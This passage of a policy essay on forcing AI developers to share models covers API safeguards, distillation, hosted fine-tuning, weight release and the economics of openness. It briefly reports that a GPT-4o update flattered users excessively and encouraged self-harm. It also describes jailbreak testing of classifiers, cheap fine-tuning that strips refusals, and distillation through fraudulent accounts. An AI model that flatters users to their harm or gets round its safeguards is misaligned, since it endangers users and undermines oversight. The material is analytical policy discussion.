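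Equal treatment also doesn't help when everyone loses access at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It restored access on July 1. The neutrality draft would have permitted the suspension because it lets developers comply with the law. Customers who had built products on Fable 5 had to switch models or wait nearly three weeks.

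### Which version of a model a customer can demand

API users' dependence on the developer also limits the spread of hazardous capabilities, because the developer keeps its filters, monitoring and account controls. It can tighten a filter the same day it finds a gap.

These controls change what a customer gets from the same model. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and prevent the main model from answering. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyberdefenders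 and infrastructure providers could use.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, though the tests did not include attempts to bypass the classifiers. An outside bug bounty then found no universal jailbreak (a general method for defeating the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The safeguards seem strong, although a determined attacker may still sometimes get through.

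The arrangement continued with version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. The two models cost the same, and they scored 74.6% (Fable) and 75.3% (Mythos) on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. For most work, a customer would therefore hardly notice the difference, but it could determine whether a company's product that tests banks' computer systems for weaknesses works at all.

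"Equal access to the model" could therefore mean several things. An order entitling every customer to Mythos would remove the safeguards on which Anthropic bases its decision to release the model widely. If customers were entitled only to Fable, a new security company would have to compete against established ones that already had Mythos. A better order would let every customer apply for Mythos under published criteria, with a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal to someone outside the developer. The developer's own security products should have to meet the same criteria.

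The neutrality draft makes an exception for protection against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity. That does not quite cover Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from customers who have done nothing wrong, as a precaution against the few who might misuse it. A rejected applicant could argue that this is unreasonable discrimination, and a court would have to judge a safety decision with little technical guidance. A legislature could avoid that by writing an explicit exception for precautions against hazardous capabilities. It would also need to require developers to justify each restriction, since they could otherwise call almost any refusal a safety measure.

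### Distillation: how outputs become another model

A company can also train its own model on an API's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The disputes are about companies distilling another developer's model without permission.

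The company starts with a model it has already trained on general text. It writes many prompts that call for a skill it wants its model to learn, such as fixing bugs in software, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. It then discards the bad answers, for instance by running the fixed software to see whether it works. Finally, it fine-tunes its own model on the remaining answers, adjusting the weights so that, at each token, the model becomes more likely to produce the one the stronger model produced.

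Training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, passes on some capability because each answer is a worked example. The web has plenty of finished programs but far fewer records of how someone found and fixed a fault, including the repairs that failed. A strong model can write millions of such records. The weaker model learns from them to write similar steps, without ever receiving the stronger model's weights, and writing those steps makes a correct final answer more likely. Hidden reasoning text is therefore especially valuable to a distiller. Token probabilities also help because they show how likely the stronger model rated every possible token at each step, while the text shows only the token it chose. A distiller can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts, as Anthropic believes the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with Claude.

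In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that distillers highly value access to the newest version. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to members of Congress the same month (Taipei Times, 2026).

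ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a September news report, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. The same month, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies concluded that distillation had significantly shortened development times and cut training costs.

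These figures count requests, not how much of the original model a distiller ends up with. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distillers could cheaply produce models that seem to match the originals "on select benchmarks". A model can match another on the tasks its developer chose to copy and still do worse on everything else.

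The ranking of open-weight models gives a rough upper limit on how far distillation has taken the accused companies. One of them, Moonshot, makes the best open-weight model, which still trails Claude Fable 5.2. Distillation presumably contributed to that model's performance, but so did Moonshot's own research, data and chips, and outsiders cannot easily separate these contributions. Anthropic says that advances at the accused laboratories depend "in significant part" on American models. It has an interest in saying so, because it competes with those laboratories and supports export controls on chips.

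Distillation weakens the safety advantage of API access without removing it. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and the distiller may then publish the weights. But a distiller can copy only what the API returns. If Fable's classifiers send a hacking request to an older model, the distiller gets the older model's answer. The distiller can still copy Fable's general programming ability, which is also useful for hacking.

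A duty to serve all customers would make distillation harder to stop, because refusing a customer is the developer's simplest defence. The neutrality draft would let a developer close fraudulent accounts, but it does not address a rival laboratory that signs up under its own name and trains on the answers. Judge Mehta sided with Google on the similar question about its search results. Permission to train on outputs would help a rival build its own model, which ordinary API access does not do, and would spread the same capabilities beyond the original developer's control. An order could allow distillation for narrow products, such as a small model that only reads contracts, and forbid it for general ones. But the developer would see only the requests, so it could not easily tell which kind of model the customer was training.

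## Fine-tuning and deeper access on the developer's servers

A company barred from training its own model on another developer's outputs could instead have that developer fine-tune a model for it. Hosted fine-tuning would give the company a more specialised product than ordinary API access, but leave it at least as dependent on the developer.

### How the developer adapts a model

The contract-review company first needs examples that each pair a prompt with the answer it wants, such as an indemnity clause with a lawyer's assessment of it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones, while Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500. The company holds some examples back for testing, uploads the rest, and chooses a base model and a few settings. The developer's servers run the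 training and store the adapted model under a separate name, and the company never receives a file it could run elsewhere. It sends requests to that name as it would to the ordinary model, and uses the held-back examples to check whether the answers have improved.

Changing every weight for each customer would be expensive, and the developer would need to store and run a separate copy of the model for each one. Google instead trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to do this.

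A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Suppose that a matrix W turns a list of 8,192 numbers, x, into another list of 8,192 numbers. W then contains 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights. LoRA freezes them and adds a correction that it computes with two much thinner matrices, A and B:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

With a rank of 16, A reduces the 8,192 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192. Each matrix contains 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 weights, so the developer trains 262,144 numbers instead of about 67 million, or one for every 256 in W. At two bytes per number, the correction takes about half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for W. B usually starts as all zeros, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Training then changes only A and B. The developer does the same for many of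 the model's other matrices.

This saving limits what training can change, because a rank-16 correction can shift the output of W in only 16 independent directions, however long the training lasts. That is often enough to teach a model a format, a style or a way of sorting documents. Full fine-tuning can change every weight and can perform better on very complex tasks. Google offers it for open models such as Llama 3.1, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, but its instructions for tuning Gemini include setting an adapter size.

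Because the original weights don't change, many customers can share one running copy of the model. Google Cloud adds each customer's adapter when a request arrives. A developer that already has a system like this could serve more fine-tuning customers with little extra hardware for each.

Customers can also supply a way to score answers instead of supplying example answers. Google Cloud calls this reinforcement learning fine-tuning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the customer's rules score each answer from −1 to 1, and training adjusts the adapter to make high-scoring answers more likely. The contract-review company could write a short program that rewards answers for citing the right clause. A few dozen to a few hundred prompts are often enough, and the customer can influence the model considerably without being able to inspect it.

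### What a competitor gains, and what it has to show the developer

Hosted fine-tuning lets a company sell a specialised product without paying to train a base model. It can also lower running costs, because the adapted model needs fewer instructions. If the contract-review company puts 6,000 tokens of instructions and sample clauses before each 30,000-token contract, fine-tuning might remove most of that text and cut the input by up to a sixth. Google can charge more to run tuned models, which would offset part of the saving.

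Like API access, hosted fine-tuning mainly benefits companies that sell applications, especially those with good data of their own. Even an order to hand over the adapter would not make a competitor independent, because the adapter modifies one particular set of weights. It is useless without the base model and won't work properly on the developer's next model. The company can take its examples and tests to another supplier, but it has to pay for the training again and may not find a suitable model to train. One customer described this problem in a Google developer forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer's live service ran on a tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June 2026, and at the time Google offered no tuning for any Gemini 3 model. An order for hosted fine-tuning would need to address retirement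 dates, for example by requiring the developer to keep a tuned model running until customers can tune its replacement.

The customer also has to show its data to the developer. For a legal software company, that data might be a few thousand contracts marked up by lawyers. These reveal more than the same number of ordinary requests because they include the expert answers that set the company's product apart. If the developer also sells legal software, or has invested in a company that does, the customer is giving this material to a possible competitor.

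Developers offer some protection for customers' data. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud promises not to train its models on customers' data without their permission. Google also lets customers control the encryption keys for their tuning jobs and tuned models. This encryption protects stored files, but the training chips normally need the data in readable form, so customers still rely on the developer's promise. The neutrality draft's rule on confidential information would make part of that promise a legal requirement. A breach would be hard to prove, however, because a developer could learn which tasks customers pay to improve without copying any contracts.

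### What leading developers offered in 2026

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to offer public fine-tuning for their best models. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service altogether. In May, it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and in July it excluded those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, but they have little reason to, because the GPT-4.1 models they can still tune will shut down on January 14, along with every tuned version. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown, although its usual minimum for generally available models is six. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement, but its fine-tuning guide does not list that model as tunable.

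Some customers valued the service. In February, Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, gave existing customers more time to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of customers have used trillions of tokens on tuned versions.

Google's offer is the strongest of the three. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that fine-tuning became generally available for three smaller Gemini 3 models on October 19 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. Training jobs run in the United States or the European Union. The notes announce no tuning for the more capable Gemini 4 models that Google released in the same weeks.

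Customers have been able to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

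An order that only required developers to "offer fine-tuning" could therefore achieve nothing, because a developer could comply by offering it on a small model more than two years old. The contract-review company would probably do better to adapt a recent open-weight model. Tessl, a software company, points out that OpenAI's withdrawal does not affect teams willing to fine-tune open-weight models. To give the company a better option than that, an order would have to cover the developer's current models and require the developer to offer tuning soon after each release.

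### How far hazardous capabilities could spread

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. Developers can screen uploads for harmful material, but this is an imperfect defence because training on harmless data can also make a model refuse less. A customer with good intentions may therefore end up with a less safe model.

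Because the developer hosts the adapted model, it has other defences. After each training job, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If the model gives too many bad answers in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which tests it failed. None of the categories deals specifically with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so an order covering the most capable models would need further tests. It would also have to let developers block models that fail, under published criteria that a rejected customer could challenge.

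The ordinary API safeguards still apply once the adapted model is in use, and the developer can withdraw it. Since November, Google has let companies that build on Gemini attach an anonymised identifier to each of their users, which helps Google act against one abuser without cutting off that company's whole service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

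Gomes uses the weakness of fine-tuning services to argue against limits on open weights. Restricting downloads, in this view, addresses only one route to an unsafe model and not the underlying problem, which is the ease of fine-tuning. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply that removing safeguards is far cheaper and irreversible when the weights are public, whereas a provider can detect an attack made through its fine-tuning service and revoke access.

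The reply is stronger on reversibility than on cost. Toh and Jain cite an attack on an open-weight model that cost just under $200, about a thousand times as much as the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experiments used different methods and models, so they don't show that closed models are cheaper to attack, but they give little support to the claim that open models are. The difference in cost arises after the attack, because someone who alters a downloaded model can give copies to any number of people, who don't have to repeat the work. An altered model on OpenAI's servers remains tied to an account that OpenAI can close.

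Gomes's argument also looks dated, because it assumes that most commercial models come with fine-tuning access, and in late 2026 the best ones appear not to. A mandate that restored this access for the most capable models would bring back part of the risk he describes. That risk would still spread much less than if the weights were released, provided the developer kept its tests and monitoring.

### Options between hosting and release

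Several technical methods could let a competitor keep its data private, or run a model on machines the developer does not control, without getting a usable copy of the weights. Some work much better than others for large models.

In split inference, the contract-review company would run the model's first few layers, or stages of calculation, on its own machines and send the resulting numbers to the developer, which would run the rest. The developer would keep most of the weights to itself and would not receive the contract as text. This is possible with large models, but it is slow. If the model represents each token with 8,192 two-byte numbers, the company must send about 490 megabytes for a 30,000-token contract. Each new token of the answer must then go back through the company's layers before the model can produce the next one. If every round trip takes a twentieth of a second, a 2,000-token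 answer takes 100 seconds longer. The privacy gain is also modest, because a developer that has all the weights can often reconstruct much of the text from the numbers it receives.

Encrypted computation gives much stronger privacy. With homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts its request, the developer runs the model on the encrypted data without being able to read it, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. A related method, secure multiparty computation, splits the data into pieces that are meaningless on their own and spreads the calculation over several computers, which must exchange messages constantly. Researchers have run small language models with both methods, but homomorphic encryption usually multiplies the amount of computing by a thousand or more. At a thousand times the normal cost, the contract analysis priced at 32 cents on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $320. That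 is too expensive for everyday use of large models, though homomorphic encryption may suit small ones that handle very sensitive data.

Hardware locking is the most practical of these options. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to chips with a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer's server checks a digital signature from the chips to confirm that they are running approved software, a step called attestation. The chips then decrypt the weights inside the protected area and run the model there. The competitor could choose the data center, keep its requests hidden from the developer and, if the approved software allowed it, fine-tune the model privately.

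Nvidia's leading data-center chips have included a protected mode for several years, and it usually slows large models only slightly. But a large model needs many chips at once, and all of them and the links between them must be protected. Gomes, who favours this kind of hardware as an alternative to restricting open weights, acknowledges that it is difficult to deal with older chips and to run attestation on a large scale. Researchers with physical access have also repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas on ordinary processors, and a competitor that owns the machines has unlimited physical access. One successful attack could release the weights permanently. A cautious order would therefore put the chips in a neutral company's data center, with guards and inspections, rather than in the competitor's own building.

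Privacy from the developer also weakens the safeguards, because the developer can't monitor requests that it can't read. With hardware locking, the approved software could include the developer's filters and report serious violations, but the developer couldn't look through conversations for new kinds of misuse. If the keys expire every month, the developer can withdraw a dangerous model, but it can also shut out a rival. A court could give the keys to an independent trustee, much as the Google judgment relies on a technical committee, and let the trustee refuse renewal only for reasons listed in the order.

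A court could also order access in stages. Casper and colleagues recommend research on giving partial access to a model before an open release, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. A court could require hosted fine-tuning immediately and postpone any decision on the weights until it had seen several months of results. Competitors would be somewhat less independent of the developer during the delay, and an open-weight model might catch up with the disputed model before it ended.

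## Released weights: what competitors gain and how developers respond

Companies that use hosted fine-tuning still depend on the developer, and an order to release the weights would end that dependence. The contract-review company could run the model wherever it liked, change any of the weights and keep the same version indefinitely. If Windsurf had held a copy of Claude, it could have kept using the model after Anthropic cut its access on five days' notice.

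### The hardware a competitor needs

A chip computes quickly only with weights in its own memory, and the largest models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-center chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The model fits on that server with about 128 gigabytes left over. That space has to hold the intermediate results for every conversation in progress, which limits how many customers the server can handle at once.

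Some open-weight models are much bigger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per weight, it would need 20 such chips, which in practice means three servers. Half a byte per weight would cut this to two servers, usually with some loss of accuracy. Most large models use only a small share of their weights for any one token, which saves computing time but not memory, because the next token may need different weights.

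If each chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. One contract analysis on Claude Fable 5.2 costs 32 cents, so $24 buys 75. The contract-review company would have to process more than 75 contracts an hour, day and night, for its own server to be cheaper, even if the model on it were just as good.

Training all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running the model. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, because it also records how the weight has been changing. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 114 chips. Training a LoRA adapter instead avoids most of this memory use.

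Few companies will buy such machines, so most will probably get an open-weight model from a host, a company that runs models for others. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running models themselves. One host, Fireworks, says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day and over 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. A company that uses a host still depends on a supplier, but it can move the same weights to another host if the price rises.

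### Who gains, and from which weights

Companies that host models would gain most directly, because they need a model's weights to sell access to it. Application companies with good data and steady demand would gain a model of their own, as the coding company Cursor already has. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that Cursor fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese open-weight model. Cursor also sells access to Claude, so Composer gives it a fallback if Anthropic changes the terms.

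Released weights would give a rival laboratory a strong starting point for further training, though it would not learn from them how to train the next model. The laboratory could also distil the model without rate limits or hidden reasoning, and with access to every token probability.

An order has to specify which weights it covers. Base weights, the weights before fine-tuning, suit a laboratory that wants to fine-tune the model itself and shape its character. They are of little use to the contract-review company, which needs a model that already follows instructions. The final (post-trained) weights can be used immediately, but they carry the developer's choices about style, refusals and reasoning, and a rival may have to train some of these away. A developer ordered to release only base weights would keep much of what its customers pay for, because a growing part of a model's skill at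 coding and other long tasks comes from the later training.

The licence terms matter as much as access to the weights. Public release lets any host offer the model, including companies that were unknown when the court wrote the order. A licence to a few named firms can include a fee, a ban on passing the weights on and security rules, but those firms have less reason to undercut each other, and a startup that isn't on the list gets no access. Even weights that anyone can download may come with conditions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Llama 3.1, released under Meta's own community licence, with DeepSeek-R1, released under the standard and very permissive MIT licence. A mandate that didn't cover licence terms would let a developer publish the weights and forbid competitors to use them.

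### How much people use open-weight models

Developers have released many models voluntarily, which gives some idea of what a mandate might do. The most popular family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Constellation Research, in August 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. People were adding roughly 180 to 210 more a day.

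This is strong evidence that developers use the freedom to modify a model, but most make only modest changes. In a slightly smaller count by Hugging Face, 70% of 134,553 Qwen derivatives were adapters, 21% were fine-tuned models and 7% were compressed copies. A hosted service could have trained many of those adapters, but it could not have let strangers download the result and build on it. The count also doesn't distinguish an afternoon's experiment from a commercial product.

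Downloads are harder to interpret. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face recorded about 2.05 billion for Qwen in the first seven months of 2026, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains that Alibaba also counted downloads from other websites. Qwen leads by either count, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated tests may fetch the same small model hundreds of times, while a host can fetch a large one once and serve thousands of customers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date. By theCUBE Research's figures, Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot, although Moonshot makes the most capable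 open-weight model.

Token counts are a closer measure of actual use. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models processed 80% of the tokens on the routing service OpenRouter, although they cost on average six times as much as open ones. Closed models also brought in nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan. But in one week of 2026, open-weight models processed 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026). OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market when Nagle and Yue studied it, and it attracts people who like to switch between models.

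Open-weight models also take a smaller share of spending than of tokens on a similar gateway run by the cloud company Vercel. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 36% of tokens in July, up from 11% in April, but took 8.6% of spending. Anthropic took 65% of spending with 30% of the tokens. These figures leave out Qwen because Vercel counts four open-weight developers, and none of the gateway data covers companies that run models on their own machines.

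A court would have trouble measuring market share, because Alibaba leads in downloads, Anthropic leads in spending, and the leader in tokens depends on the service and the month. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, argues that revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic are so hard to compare that an authority may have to examine competition directly instead of calculating shares first. A plaintiff who wanted Anthropic's weights would cite its lead in spending. Anthropic could reply that its customers can switch models on Vercel's gateway by changing one line of code.

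### Price competition among hosts

When many hosts can run identical weights, none can charge much more than the others for the same speed and reliability, so the price should fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity. A closed model's price has no such limit, because its developer controls every copy. Lower prices are the clearest benefit of public release for customers who never work with the weights directly.

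The price data fit this account but don't prove it. According to MIT Sloan, open models cost an average of 23 cents per million tokens in 2025, and closed models cost $1.86. Some of that difference must reflect size and quality, since the open models were on average less capable. The newest large open models are not especially cheap. Tunguz estimated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Vercel found that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel values every request at the original developer's list price, so its figures can't show how far independent hosts undercut one another.

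If a court ordered Anthropic to release a model, customers could expect a lower price for it, though perhaps not a very low one. The saving would depend on how much of the current price is profit and how much pays for chips, which outsiders don't know.

### What a mandate adds to the models already available

The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by about three months in early December. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and had estimated three months in October 2025. The gap varies by task. On a test of understanding IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

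A one-off order would lose most of its value within months. By the time a court had heard an appeal, competitors could probably download a better model than the one in dispute. For competitors to keep up with the leader, a mandate would have to cover each new model soon after launch.

Even so, the months matter commercially. Customers on Vercel's gateway paid 4.4 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's, although they could have switched to much cheaper models by changing one line of code. In coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending. Customers will evidently pay much more for the best model for some work, and a mandate would let hosts compete for that work. It would change little for simple tasks, where open-weight models are already good enough.

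A weights mandate would also protect competitors if voluntary releases stopped. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published its Llama weights through 2025 but in 2026 withheld those of its new model, Muse Spark. Alibaba releases many Qwen models, yet Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates that lead to the summer of 2025. For a company whose customers won't accept a Chinese model, the relevant gap in December was Amazon's, whose model trailed by 177 days. An American developer's weights would therefore be worth more to that company.

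The losers from a weights mandate would include companies that compete by giving weights away. Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel's gateway quadrupled in July, to 2.3%, after it released Kimi K3. If the leading closed model became free to download, many of those customers would have no reason to choose Kimi. Brave raised the same problem about cheap access to Google's search results.

### How a developer might change its fees

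A developer required to be more open can respond by changing other terms, including its price. Xu and colleagues study this in a two-period economic model, revised in November 2026. In the first period, an established developer is the only seller, and it chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or low fee per unit of use. An application company, such as the contract-review company, then decides how much work to put into adapting the developer's model. In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the application company stays or switches.

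Adapting a model to quality Q costs the application company

cQ² / (1 + η)

where c is a constant and η is the model's openness. More openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the company does more of it and uses the model more.

In the second period, the company's experience and the developer's openness pull in opposite directions. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model, by a factor of 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is the quality reached in the first period and k is the strength of learning. But whatever the first developer published also helps the company adapt the rival's model, by a factor of 1 + η₁. With both developers charging the low fee by then, the company stays only if

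kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The established developer therefore has three strategies worth considering. Under "Harvest" it charges the high fee, opens fully and accepts that the customer will leave. Under "Defend" it charges the high fee but limits openness just enough to keep the customer. Under "Dominate" it charges the low fee, so the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. That experience makes the customer less likely to switch, so the developer can be more open than under Defend.

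A mandate for full openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer can't keep the customer even with a low fee. A developer that would have chosen Dominate no longer gains from a low fee, so it switches to Harvest and raises the fee. The customer may then do less adaptation in the first period, even though adaptation has become easier. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when this loss outweighs the second-period gain from a rival model that is easier to adapt. They measure the outcome by total welfare, which is the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

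The trap can be real in the model and still be rare. In one of their illustrations, use brings the application company 5 per unit, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and full openness is 1.5. Their formulas then give these ranges:

| Strength of learning (k) | Developer's choice without a mandate | Effect of full openness on total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.192 | Harvest | None |
| 0.192 to 0.237 | Defend | Rises |
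| 0.237 to 0.257 | Dominate | Rises, despite the higher fee |
| 0.257 to 0.267 | Dominate | Falls: the openness trap |

The analysis covers k only up to 0.267. At k = 0.26, the developer would choose an openness of 1.41 without a mandate, so the mandate adds very little openness. But the fee rises fivefold and total welfare drops by about 3%. First-period quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period quality rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. At k = 0.25, the fee rises just as much, but welfare grows by 6%. With these parameter values, the trap covers about 4% of the range. Other values would widen or eliminate it.

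The trap can disappear if the application company can still use what it has learned after it switches models. Xu and colleagues test this by letting first-period work also reduce the cost of adapting the rival's model. In the same illustration, the trap disappears once the learning coefficient for the rival's model reaches about 0.005, compared with roughly 0.26 for the original model, so even a little transfer is enough there. The lawyers' marked-up contracts and the tests the contract-review company wrote for one model would also be useful with another, which suggests that some transfer is normal.

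Evidence on how readily customers switch models is mixed. Among larger customers on Vercel's gateway, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix between June and July, but these customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 100 technology executives in which some said that investing in prompts and automated workflows had made switching more expensive.

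The argument's most important limit is its definition of "openness". Xu and colleagues use a single number for how much weights, documentation, tools, stable interfaces and licence terms together reduce the work of adaptation, so a developer could score fairly high without releasing any weights. The customer in their model always pays the developer's fee, because the model leaves out other hosts and companies that run the weights themselves.

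An order to publish weights under a permissive licence would make that assumption false. If the developer raised its fee fivefold, the contract-review company could get the same model from another host. The openness trap therefore applies better to an order to publish documentation and tools for a closed model than to an order to release weights. It could still affect customers who need the developer's own service, for instance because nobody else has enough chips to run the model.

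### Rules a developer can pay to ignore

Xu and colleagues assume that the developer complies, but *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets it accept a penalty instead. The regulator sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for how open a model must be, and a penalty for falling short. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of following rules from which open models are exempt, as some are under the EU's AI Act. The developer chooses how open to make the model, and a specialist company decides how much to improve it.

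The developer opens its model up to the threshold only if the penalty is larger than what opening would cost it:

threshold × (revenue given up + cost of preparing the release − gain in reputation − hosting costs saved)

A stricter threshold therefore requires a larger penalty. The penalty must also be larger for a better model, because its developer gives up more revenue by complying. A fine large enough to make a middling developer publish may be a tolerable business expense for the leading developer, whose weights competitors want most.

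Qiu and colleagues find that a mandate's effect depends on how good the model is to begin with. For a weak model, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off, because they share the revenue from the specialist's improvements. For a strong model, openness can help the specialist only at the developer's expense. If the penalty is too small for the openness threshold, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, and both companies lose. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

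Unlike Xu and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues include the cost of running the model, which moves to the specialist as openness increases, so their analysis is closer to a release of weights. But it has only one developer and one specialist, so it leaves out price competition between hosts and rival laboratories building on the release. Both papers support predicting how the developer will respond before setting the terms. A court order against one company leaves less room for the response that Qiu and colleagues describe, because defying a court risks penalties that grow until the company complies.

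### Would developers keep training new models?

Neither paper answers the main objection to forced release, that a developer will spend less on its next model if competitors get it for free. Xu and colleagues hold model quality fixed, and Qiu and colleagues start after the developer has built its model. Judge Mehta heard the same dispute about Google's search data. The best evidence comes from cases where governments forced companies to license patents.

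The 1956 settlement that opened AT&T's patents is one such case. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared those patents with similar ones from other companies in the same technical fields and years. It measured follow-on innovation by how often other inventors' later patents cited each group. Relative to the comparison patents, AT&T's gained citations outside telecommunications but not within it, where AT&T still controlled the equipment market. A company that gets a leading model's weights might likewise gain little from them if the developer also controls the default assistant on most phones.

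The First World War provides a cleaner experiment. The United States seized German-owned patents and let American companies license them, but nobody planned this as innovation policy. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) used nearly 130,000 chemical patents to compare narrow fields with and without such licences, before and after the war. American invention rose by about 20% in the licensed fields. The full effect took years to appear, since a patent doesn't contain all the practical knowledge needed to make a dye or a drug. Weights would help much faster, because a competitor can run them the day it receives them.

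Those results concern the companies that received the licences. In *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) found that invention in Germany, where the patent owners were based, rose by roughly 30% in the affected fields compared with others. One explanation is that new American competitors forced German companies to work harder. The study does not support the idea that losing control of some patents always discourages the owner.

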